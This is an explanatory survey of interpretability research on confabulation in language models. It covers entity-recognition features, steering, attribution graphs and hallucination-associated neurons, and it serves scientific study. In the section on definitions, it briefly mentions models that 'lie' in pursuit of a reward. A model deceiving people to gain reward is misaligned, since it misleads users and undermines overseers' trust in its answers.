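# Does confabulation in language models have an identifiable internal mechanism?

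## Confabulation, and what finding its mechanism would mean

In research on language models, a confabulation is a fluent, confident and false answer that a model gives when it lacks, or fails to use, the knowledge needed to answer the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked 784 factual questions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and counted 402 confabulations. When asked who directed the 1993 film *Three Colors: Blue*, the model named Jean-Pierre Jeunet instead of Krzysztof Kieślowski. When asked who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, it named Konrad Adenauer, who had left office in 1963, instead of Willy Brandt. Both answers are of the right kind, since Jeunet was a film director working in France in those years and Adenauer had been a West German chancellor, and their wording gives no sign that they are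 false.

The model's own probabilities are also of little use for predicting whether an answer is correct. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. The tokens in these two answers had an average probability of about 0.95. Over the whole question set, the average was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped so much that Kazei judged the measure unusable as a predictor.

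Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have therefore looked for the source of confabulated answers in the model's internal states. Some point to a circuit that normally detects whether a name is familiar but sometimes misfires. Others have proposed a small set of neurons, or a direction in the model's internal states along which fabricated answers differ from honest ones. Some researchers doubt that confabulation has a mechanism of its own, because a model may produce an answer in exactly the same way whether or not it has the fact. Others suspect that the term "confabulation" covers several unrelated failures.

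### What counts as a confabulation

In a lie, unlike a confabulation, the truth is available and the falsehood serves some end. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, exclude cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward because, they argue, a different mechanism produces a similar symptom. They also define "confabulation" more narrowly than the definition above, limiting it to wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kazei ran the model only once per question, without randomness, so could not have applied that criterion.

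A slip on a known fact happens after the model has recalled the relevant knowledge. A model that recalls two dates correctly but miscalculates the number of years between them has made an arithmetic mistake rather than invented a fact. The distinction is less clear when a model gives the right name nine times and a wrong one the tenth. The tenth answer is a confabulation if the model failed to recall the stored fact, but a reader can't tell whether that happened from the text of a single answer.

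Abstention is declining to answer because the model does not know. A safety refusal, which declines a harmful request, is a separate behaviour, though the wording is sometimes similar. Of these behaviours, abstention is the hardest to distinguish from confabulation in practice. When Kazei asked who starred in the 2025 film *Mickey 17*, the model replied that as of its knowledge cutoff in 2023 there was no such film. The automatic grader, a second copy of the same model, counted this as an abstention, although the reply wrongly denies that the film exists. But when the model denied that Ridley Scott had made a sequel to *Gladiator*, the same grader marked the answer wrong. A stricter grader, a Gemini model with web search, reviewed all 784 answers and marked 38 of the 147 supposed abstentions wrong, about a quarter. The results of a study that compares "confabulations" with "abstentions" therefore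 depend a good deal on the grader.

These errors are better known as hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination, in psychiatry, is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. Confabulation, which occurs in dementia, brain injury and Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, means producing false details without recognising them as false. Smith and colleagues think this better describes a system that reconstructs answers from learned patterns, though they grant that the word is less well known and that borrowing any psychiatric term risks making models sound human. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the term is kinder to people with mental illness and does not suggest intent to deceive. They also observe that many papers use the two words interchangeably.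 Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise both metaphors.

The clinical definition includes the phrase "without recognising them as false", which is a claim about internal processes. Whether a model has some internal sign that its answer is wrong is disputed, so the definition at the top leaves the phrase out. Smith and colleagues take the analogy further and compare language models to a left brain hemisphere working without the right one. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) limits the resemblance to observable behaviour and calls the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. That seems the safer position, because the word "confabulation" describes an output and is not evidence about the network that produced it.

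### How a transformer answers a factual question

Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a test case in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Qwen3-1.7B). This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position, the running vector to which every layer of the model adds its output. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, each with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer changes the incoming vector *h* by two additions:

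*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h*ₙₑₓₜ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

The final vector is the initial one plus everything the sublayers have added, so a researcher can separate this sum into its parts and ask how much each component contributed to the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

The attention sublayer consists of several heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector, and applies the softmax function, which turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add to 1. The head then uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and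 adds the result to the current position's stream. At the final "of", a head whose query matches the key at "Jordan" will bring over information from that name.

The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

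After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. Much of the research on confabulation focuses on the state just before the first of these tokens, when the model has processed the whole question but written nothing. Kazei found that nearly all of Qwen's abstentions open with the words "As of", so whether the model abstains depends a good deal on the first token, although an answer can open that way and still state something false.

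The standard account of how "basketball" gets into the final vector has two main stages. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) intervened on activations inside GPT-style models and found that the ones that determined a factual prediction were in middle-layer MLP sublayers, as these processed the subject's tokens. On the standard account, early and middle MLP sublayers enrich the subject's representation by adding what the model has stored about Jordan, including his sport, to the vector at "Jordan".

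Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the second stage by cutting attention links between positions. Information reached the final position at two critical points, first from the relation ("plays the sport of") and then from the subject. Later attention heads then extracted the attribute in question from the enriched subject. MLP sublayers also extracted the attribute in 31.3% of the cases they analysed, though attention did so much more often. Blocking attention to the subject's positions reduced attention's extraction rate to 30.2%.

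*Summing Up the Facts* describes heads that draw on both the subject and the relation, including one in layer 22 that specialises in sports. Jordan's sport ranks first in the whole vocabulary when only this head's contribution from the name is counted, and second when only its contribution from the relation words is counted. So the name and the relation words contribute separately to the logits, and their contributions add up. If this is right, a name the model had never seen would remove the first contribution, but the words "plays the sport of" would still favour some sport.

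It is uncertain how widely this account applies. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that in the Qwen-based ones the attention modules of the earliest layers contribute more to recall than the MLP modules. The model that credited Jeunet with Kieślowski's film belongs to that family. Anyone attributing its errors to faulty enrichment in the MLP sublayers would first have to show that enrichment happens there.

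### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the coming answer will be wrong. Studies often report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses that information.

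Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output by steering, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. The direction may come from a probe's weights or from the difference between average activations for two kinds of answer.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 2,048, and a probe for abstention had learned the weights (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −1. An activation (*x*, *y*) then scores 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* − 1. A positive score predicts that the model will abstain, and a negative score predicts that it will confabulate. The activation (1, −1) scores 0.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.2, so the probe predicts confabulation. A steering push of strength 3 along the probe's direction adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and moves the activation to (2.8, 1.4), which scores 1.68 + 1.12 − 1 = 1.8. The probe now predicts abstention,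 as it must, because the push was along the direction the probe measures. Whether the model actually abstains has to be tested. If its later layers depended only on 0.8*x* − 0.6*y*, the push would leave that quantity at 1.4 and the answer would not change.

In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and records what the model does without it. Activation patching instead replaces the output with the same component's output from a run on another prompt. A weak effect does not rule out the component's involvement, since transformers often contain redundant pathways and another part may perform the same function.

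Neurons are awkward units for this kind of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides features to analyse instead, which are directions that ideally each respond to one recognisable thing. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The SAE that Kazei applied to Qwen3-1.7B describes each state with 50 of its 32,768 features and reproduces about half of the variance, so a search of its dictionary can miss whatever lies in the other half.

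An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the token the model produced. To build one, researchers commonly replace the MLP sublayers with a cross-layer transcoder, an approximation that is easier to interpret, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The graph therefore describes the substitute model and is accurate for the original only as far as the approximation is good. It also covers only one token of one answer.

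### Five tests for a claimed mechanism

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way activations, the units that represent information in them, or the transformations applied to them are organised to produce a behaviour. One way to describe a mechanism is as a circuit, which is a set of components or features and the connections between them. The survey also proposes criteria for judging claims about mechanisms, including causal validity, completeness and stability. Adapting these criteria to confabulation gives five tests, and a candidate mechanism can pass some and fail others.

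1. It predicts the behaviour. The activity of the candidate should indicate which answers the model will fabricate, and it should do so better than the wording of the question does. Wording can be surprisingly informative. In Kazei's question set, a classifier that saw only simple features of the text could tell 95% of the time whether a question concerned events after the model's training cutoff, because nearly all such questions name a year. A probe on the same questions could score well by picking up the year.

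2. Changing it changes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity, the share of a behaviour that disappears when the researcher ablates the candidate, from sufficiency, the share that remains when only the candidate is left working. If a model fabricated answers to 40 questions in 100, and to 10 after the ablation, necessity would be 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. The figure means little until the researcher has also ablated random components of the same size and seen what that does. Perfect scores are not to be expected. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and rarely is one small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

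3. It is specific to the behaviour. A model reduced to gibberish no longer confabulates, so a fall in fabricated answers can come from plain damage. The survey measures specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose an ablation cuts fabricated answers by 30 percentage points, correct answers by 20 and grammatical sentences by 10. Specificity is then 30/60, or 0.5. For confabulation the control that matters most is correct answering. A component that both kinds of answer need may be part of how the model answers questions at all, and switching it off would stop the true answers along with the false ones.

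4. Another run or another method finds the same parts. Two SAEs that start from different random seeds can end up with different dictionaries, and the size of a circuit depends on the threshold at which the researcher discards weak connections. Rewording the questions is a cheap check of the same sort, since the effect of an intervention ought to survive a paraphrase. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses counts for more than a repeat of one method. If a probe, an SAE and an ablation study each single out different components, at least some of them have found something other than the mechanism, or else several sets of parts can do the same job.

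5. It holds on other data and other models. Most studies of confabulation use short factual questions and small open models, and most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time. A candidate that emerged from questions about film directors should also work on medicine or law, and in answers that run to several paragraphs, where a false detail may turn up long after the first token. Transfer between models is harder to demand. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the idea that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, and weaker support for the idea that they represent things in the same way, so the role a component plays may carry over where its location does not. The result from Choe and colleagues on Qwen is a warning that even the role can shift from one family to the next. A candidate that fails here may still be the correct explanation for the model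 in which it was found, but it is then a finding about that model and not yet about confabulation in general.

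## The view that a faulty recognition circuit lets fabricated answers through

The most fully worked-out candidate for a mechanism concerns names. On this view a chat model abstains by default, and it answers only when features that respond to familiar people, films or places switch the abstention off. Confabulation happens when those features respond to a name although the fact in question is missing. Kazei's question about *Three Colors: Blue* would be a typical case. The title is familiar enough to switch off abstention, the director's name does not surface, and the model, by now committed to answering, supplies Jeunet's instead. (This illustrates the view; it is not a finding about Qwen3-1.7B.)

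The behaviour of language models gives this view considerable support, even without evidence from inside them. A language model first learns to continue text, and a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" nearly always continues with a sport. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave that sentence, with its invented name, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Without chat formatting, the model continued with pickleball. When they asked in chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Chat training must have added something that suppresses the guess, and if it fails, the model should give the guess as its answer.

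How much a model knows also seems to be separate from how readily it answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' descriptions of entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the entity correctly 38.80% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%, which implies that Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. A gate between the question and the answer would explain this gap, but interpretability research would have to establish whether such a gate works by recognising names.

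### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, open Google models with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, along with attributes such as birthplace, director, population and album. They then had the models fill in the attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. The labels are rough, as they acknowledge, because a model can get an attribute right by chance or have information about an entity that no question covered.

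They then applied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of these models, to the residual stream at the last token of each name, and recorded which features were active. A feature's score as a detector of unknown entities is

*s*(unknown) = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known)

where *f* is the fraction of entities in that class on which the feature is active. A feature that fires on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.75 for players. Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, kept the lowest of the four, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature scoring 0.75, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would therefore beat one scoring 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth. They chose a known-entity feature in the same way with the subtraction reversed, and they excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of the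 tokens in random text.

The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off after about layer 9. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Misspelt and invented names consist of improbable tokens, so the features might only reflect how predictable the text is. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on a large web corpus and found almost no relation between a chosen feature's activity and the probability of the token. The strongest correlation was 0.067 across both Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on which they repeated the study with a different set of SAEs.

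They also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which gives some idea of how often recognition fails. The known-entity feature fired on 6% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 13.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, while the unknown-entity feature fired on 53%, 76% and 55% respectively. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, so these are not exact error rates. Still, the unknown-entity feature failed to fire on nearly half of the songs in the two Gemma models.

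### Steering a chat model towards abstention or invention

These features come from the base models, which Google had trained only to continue text. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect abstention in the chat versions, whose further training includes examples that encourage it. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and added the direction of a chosen feature to the activations at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. They then counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases. For comparison, they did the same with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

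Adding the unknown-entity direction to Gemma 2 2B raised abstention to almost 100% for all four types of entity, and it also made the model abstain on a question about a well-known basketball player. Altering the model's weights so that no component could write along this direction sharply reduced abstention. Adding the known-entity direction lowered abstention only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, on whom it had previously abstained. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce abstention at all. The study therefore supports the claim that a sign of unfamiliarity causes abstention better than it supports the claim that would explain confabulation, that a false sign of familiarity releases an invented answer.

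Ferrando and colleagues also steered the model very strongly, using strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector in those layers. The effect can be uneven, as their results for Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to Gemma 2 2B, show. Without steering, the model confabulated that he was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200, 300 and 400 along the unknown-entity direction, it abstained. At 500, well within the chosen range, it introduced a new falsehood, writing that the question was about "a professional soccer player". It abstained again at 600, asked for the correct spelling of the name at 700, and by 1,200 began its reply with a fragment of a word. The direction is clearly related to abstention, but steering along it does not reliably make the model abstain.

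Ferrando and colleagues find it striking that a direction from a base model controls abstention, which only the chat model was trained to do. They suggest that chat training reuses an existing recognition signal. On this reading, recognition develops while the model is learning to continue text, and later training links abstention to it. The strength of that link can vary between developers' models. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Kazei found that a Llama model abstained 62.9% of the time and a Qwen model 1.7%, so abstaining by default can hardly be common to all chat models.

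### The effect on attention

Recognition may also affect how the model retrieves facts. Ferrando and colleagues patched activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones and found a recall circuit in Gemma much like the one in the standard two-stage account. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract attributes from it. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, extract tokens such as "Raptors" and "NBA" from the name Kawhi Leonard. Both attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

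Steering with the unknown-entity direction at the name made later heads attend to the name less, even when the entity was a known one, and steering with the known-entity direction made them attend to it more. Steering probably does this by changing the keys, which the heads compute from the altered residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues compared each chosen feature with ten random ones over 100 prompts. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-ranked feature beat nine.

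Besides permitting an answer, false recognition would also do harm by directing the model's extraction heads towards a name about which the model has stored little information. This is a conjecture, because the experiment measured attention but did not check which answers the heads then produced.

In a smaller experiment on whether the model can report what these features detect, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity. It leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made "Yes" less likely for known entities, and steering with the known-entity feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. In another small experiment, on the older chat model Gemma 2B, they excluded abstentions and looked for features that differ between right and wrong answers. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.732, and it also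 fires on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. A signal related to coming errors is therefore present after the question and before the answer, but it misses many of them.

### How an attribution graph is built

Ferrando and colleagues chose their features by contrasting known and unknown names, then investigated what those features do. Lindsey and colleagues started instead from a single token that Claude 3.5 Haiku had produced and traced backwards to whatever had contributed to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

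The cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP sublayers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. On its own, the transcoder is only a rough substitute. In a separate 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms that exactly correct the difference, and they freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling step at the values the original model had on that prompt.

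With those parts frozen, the influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active the source is and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of the connection between them, summed over every linear path. Adding up all the edges into a target gives its total input, and the target is active only if that total exceeds a threshold. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning usually removes about nine in ten of the nodes at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group related features by hand, label the groups, and test the resulting story by strengthening or suppressing the groups in the original model.

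### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the first token of Haiku's apology about Michael Batkin. One group of features, related to sports, pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a second group of "can't answer" features outweighed it. These features are active in text where an assistant corrects a question or says it has too little information, and they push towards the opening "I apologize". They received input from features that are active in nearly any conversation in chat format, which is the evidence that the model declines to answer by default. They also received input from features for unfamiliar names. Those features were in turn activated by the tokens of Batkin's name and by a general feature for first names, so the model also seems to treat names as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

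For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppose, with invented numbers and a threshold of zero, that the chat format contributes +3 to a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name +2, and a strongly active "known answer" feature −6. Batkin's name then gives a total of 5, so the feature is active and the model abstains. Jordan's gives 3 − 6 = −3, so the feature is inactive and doesn't suppress the word "basketball". A mistake requires only enough inhibition to cancel the default. If the unfamiliar-name features are inactive, a "known answer" feature at 60% of its strength for Jordan contributes −3.6 and brings the total to −0.6, below the threshold.

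Several interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, once chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model abstain on Jordan, which the circuit as drawn does not predict. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity on those prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found capture only part of the mechanism.

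The two studies agree on the outline of the mechanism but differ on which part has the most control. In Gemma 2 2B, the unfamiliarity feature has a strong effect, even for a famous player, and the familiarity feature has a weak one. In Haiku, the reverse is true. These results may not conflict, because the features are not equivalent. Those in Haiku come from a different kind of dictionary, and the "known answer" group may respond to more than names. Still, neither study strictly replicates the other, since they did not find the same parts playing the same roles.

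### A real researcher credited with the wrong paper

The Batkin experiment forces the model to confabulate. The case that comes closest to explaining ordinary confabulation involves Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it apologised and said it could not confidently name one.

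For Batson, the graph looked much like the one for Batkin. Two features for unknown names fed the active "can't answer" features, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active. Strengthening these "known answer" features made the model invent a paper, and strengthening them further increased the effect. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, although more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the unknown-name and "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially suppressed the active "known answer" and "known entity" features, the inhibited features recovered and the model eventually abstained.

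This case study is the best single piece of evidence for the view. It starts from a mistake the model made on its own, identifies the recognition features active during it, and removes the mistake by suppressing them. Suppression does not supply the missing fact, so abstention is the right outcome. However, the case study reports only one natural confabulation and one contrasting name. It gives no rate across many researchers and does not include the check on correct answers needed to show specificity. Suppressing "known answer" features also made the model less certain about Jordan's sport, so suppression strong enough to stop the false Karpathy answer could, if applied generally, also stop many true ones.

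### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. They call the examples existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, and they cannot guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They write that even in the successful cases, their account covers a small fraction of what the model is doing.

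Two limits of the graphs matter especially for abstention. First, they show only active features, but on this account a confabulation depends on the "can't answer" features being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method cannot by default explain why a feature is inactive. The researchers found the relevant features by comparing prompts about known and unknown names, so they needed a hypothesis before they could find the circuit. Second, the graphs hold attention fixed, so they can't show the effect that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma, where recognition changes how strongly later heads attend to a name. If Haiku has the same pathway, the published circuit omits it.

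The interventions are only partly independent evidence for the circuit, because the way the researchers apply a change forces its effects on features in the layers before a chosen point to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's actual output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, gives another reason for caution. In a toy model whose true workings were known, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of direct ones, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the real pathway. The usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. The outputs about Batkin and Karpathy are still good evidence that the "known answer" features matter, but weaker evidence that the features are connected as the graph shows.

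### Attempts to repeat the findings

Several groups have since rebuilt the attribution-graph method for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, say these efforts have reproduced many of the original findings. Their examples on small models include two-step reasoning, ambiguous clauses, spelling and comparing years, but not the circuit for abstention. They also caution that a graph traces a single run and does not give a general algorithm, so a claim about confabulation in general would need graphs from many prompts.

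*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an informal test of the Batkin example on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The model initially gave golf a probability of 12.1% as Batkin's sport and basketball 3.4%. The test then boosted the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. A boost of twice their normal activity raised basketball to 12.5%, making it the top answer. At five times, basketball fell to 1.6% and the predictions broke down. The post presents this as recognition causing a hallucination, but features specific to Jordan presumably include ones for basketball, so the boost may simply have supplied the answer. In Haiku, strengthening the "known answer" features produced arbitrary sports, which is closer to what should happen if recognition only lets the model guess.

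The same post searched for a shared recognition circuit by removing 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of three invented counterparts. This caused a drop of 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for 535 random features, and the post concludes that the shared features are not the circuit. The comparison is unfair because the random set was five times as large, and the shared features had slightly more effect per feature. The post also notes that a base model has no trained habit of abstaining, so the test could not have reproduced the most distinctive part of the Haiku account.

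Two studies of Polish models support the more basic claim that models represent familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that a simple probe could separate famous names from fabricated ones almost perfectly in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reported that steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce it, whereas the two effects were less balanced in Ferrando and colleagues' results with Gemma. Together with the Llama replication, these studies make the existence of an internal familiarity signal one of the better-supported findings in the area. The evidence that this signal plays a role in natural confabulations still comes mostly from the Karpathy case.

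### Why recognition misfires, and where the false answer comes from

The account describes what happens when recognition fails but only partly explains why it fails. The simplest suggestion is that familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether the model has a particular fact about that person. Haiku may have plenty of information about Karpathy but no reliable link from him to the title of a paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may only be estimating, from the name, whether it is likely to have the answer, and they doubt that the features reflect any deeper awareness of its own knowledge.

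The Bielik study fits this suggestion. Familiarity was already easy to read in the smallest model, while factual knowledge depended much more on size, so a small model should recognise many names but recall little about them. The familiarity signal was also poor at separating real but obscure entities from invented ones, and the study warns against using it to detect errors about familiar entities, which are the errors the recognition account has to explain.

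Ferrando and colleagues' design does little to fill the gap. By discarding entities for which a model got exactly one attribute right, they removed many of the cases in which the model is most likely to recognize an entity without knowing much about it. A more direct test would compare several hundred natural confabulations with correct answers and abstentions about equally famous entities, to see whether the recognition features are more active before the confabulations than before the abstentions. To show a misfire, researchers would also have to find something that distinguishes confabulations from correct answers, since on this account recognition is active in both. It would also be useful to know how the recognition signal leads to a decision. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) accepts that misfiring recognition can produce hallucinations but argues that earlier work had not identified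 the components behind the choice between answering and abstaining.

Why the model gives a particular false answer is a separate question. For Karpathy, Lindsey and colleagues observe that a model committed to answering would naturally pick a famous paper from his field. That is sensible, but their experiments concern whether Haiku answers, and they do not explain why it picked that paper over other famous ones. The Jordan graph provides a clue, because two pathways in it supported "basketball". One depended on features for Jordan, and the other, activated by the word "sport", promoted the names of sports in general. With an unknown name, the first pathway contributes nothing, but the second still promotes sports once abstention is suppressed. The recognition circuit does not determine which sport the model names.

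## The view that a few neurons or components are responsible

Research on the recognition of names began with a guess that the signal inside the model represents familiarity. Other researchers instead search all the parts of a model for those whose activity correlates with false answers. If a few parts out of several hundred thousand are enough to predict false answers, they become a candidate for the mechanism, whatever they respond to. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched single neurons. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues searched larger parts, whole attention heads and MLP sublayers, for those that tip a model between answering and abstaining.

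### Measuring what one neuron contributes

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly all ten times without abstaining. This filter removes most slips on known facts, which would produce a mix of right and wrong answers, but it can't remove falsehoods that the model learned in training and reliably repeats, which arguably aren't confabulations. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark the words in each answer that stated the factual claim, so that openings such as "The answer is" would not affect the comparison.

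A neuron's activation says little about its influence, because the second matrix of the MLP sublayer may shrink it to almost nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore measured what reaches the residual stream. If neuron *j* has activation *z*ⱼ and its column in the second matrix is *w*ⱼ, the neuron adds the vector *z*ⱼ*w*ⱼ to the sublayer's total output *h*. Its contribution at a token, a measure called CETT, is the ratio of the two lengths:

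CETTⱼ = ‖*z*ⱼ*w*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖

Suppose the activation is 2 and the column is (0.3, 0.4). The neuron then adds (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the whole sublayer adds (6, 8), which has length 10, the neuron's contribution is 0.1. With an activation of −2, the neuron would push the stream in the opposite direction, but its contribution would still be 0.1. A high contribution therefore shows that a neuron had a large effect on the stream at that token, but not which answer it made more likely.

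For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from the answer tokens of true responses and from the remaining tokens of both. They designed it this way to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim or to sentence structure. (The equation printed in the paper swaps the labels for true and false answers, which contradicts the text and looks like a misprint.)

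### How the penalty leaves a handful

The classifier is a logistic regression, a probe that gives each neuron's score a weight *θ*ⱼ and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the answer is false. Training minimises

prediction error + *λ* × (|*θ*₁| + |*θ*₂| + …)

The second term, the L1 penalty, makes the result sparse. A weight moves away from zero only if doing so lowers the prediction error by more than *λ* per unit of weight. With *λ* at 0.5, a neuron that would lower the error by 0.3 per unit gets a weight of exactly zero, even if its small contribution is real.

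When two neurons rise and fall together and so carry the same information, the penalty can lead the classifier to give all the weight to one of them. Which one it selects may depend on small accidents in the data. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that neurons selected this way predict false answers, but found that they are not uniquely suited to doing so.

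Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights, whose activity correlates with false answers, H-neurons. Depending on the model, there are between 0.01 and 0.35 H-neurons per thousand neurons. Gemma-3-4B has about 35, out of 348,160 MLP neurons by Cavus and colleagues' count.

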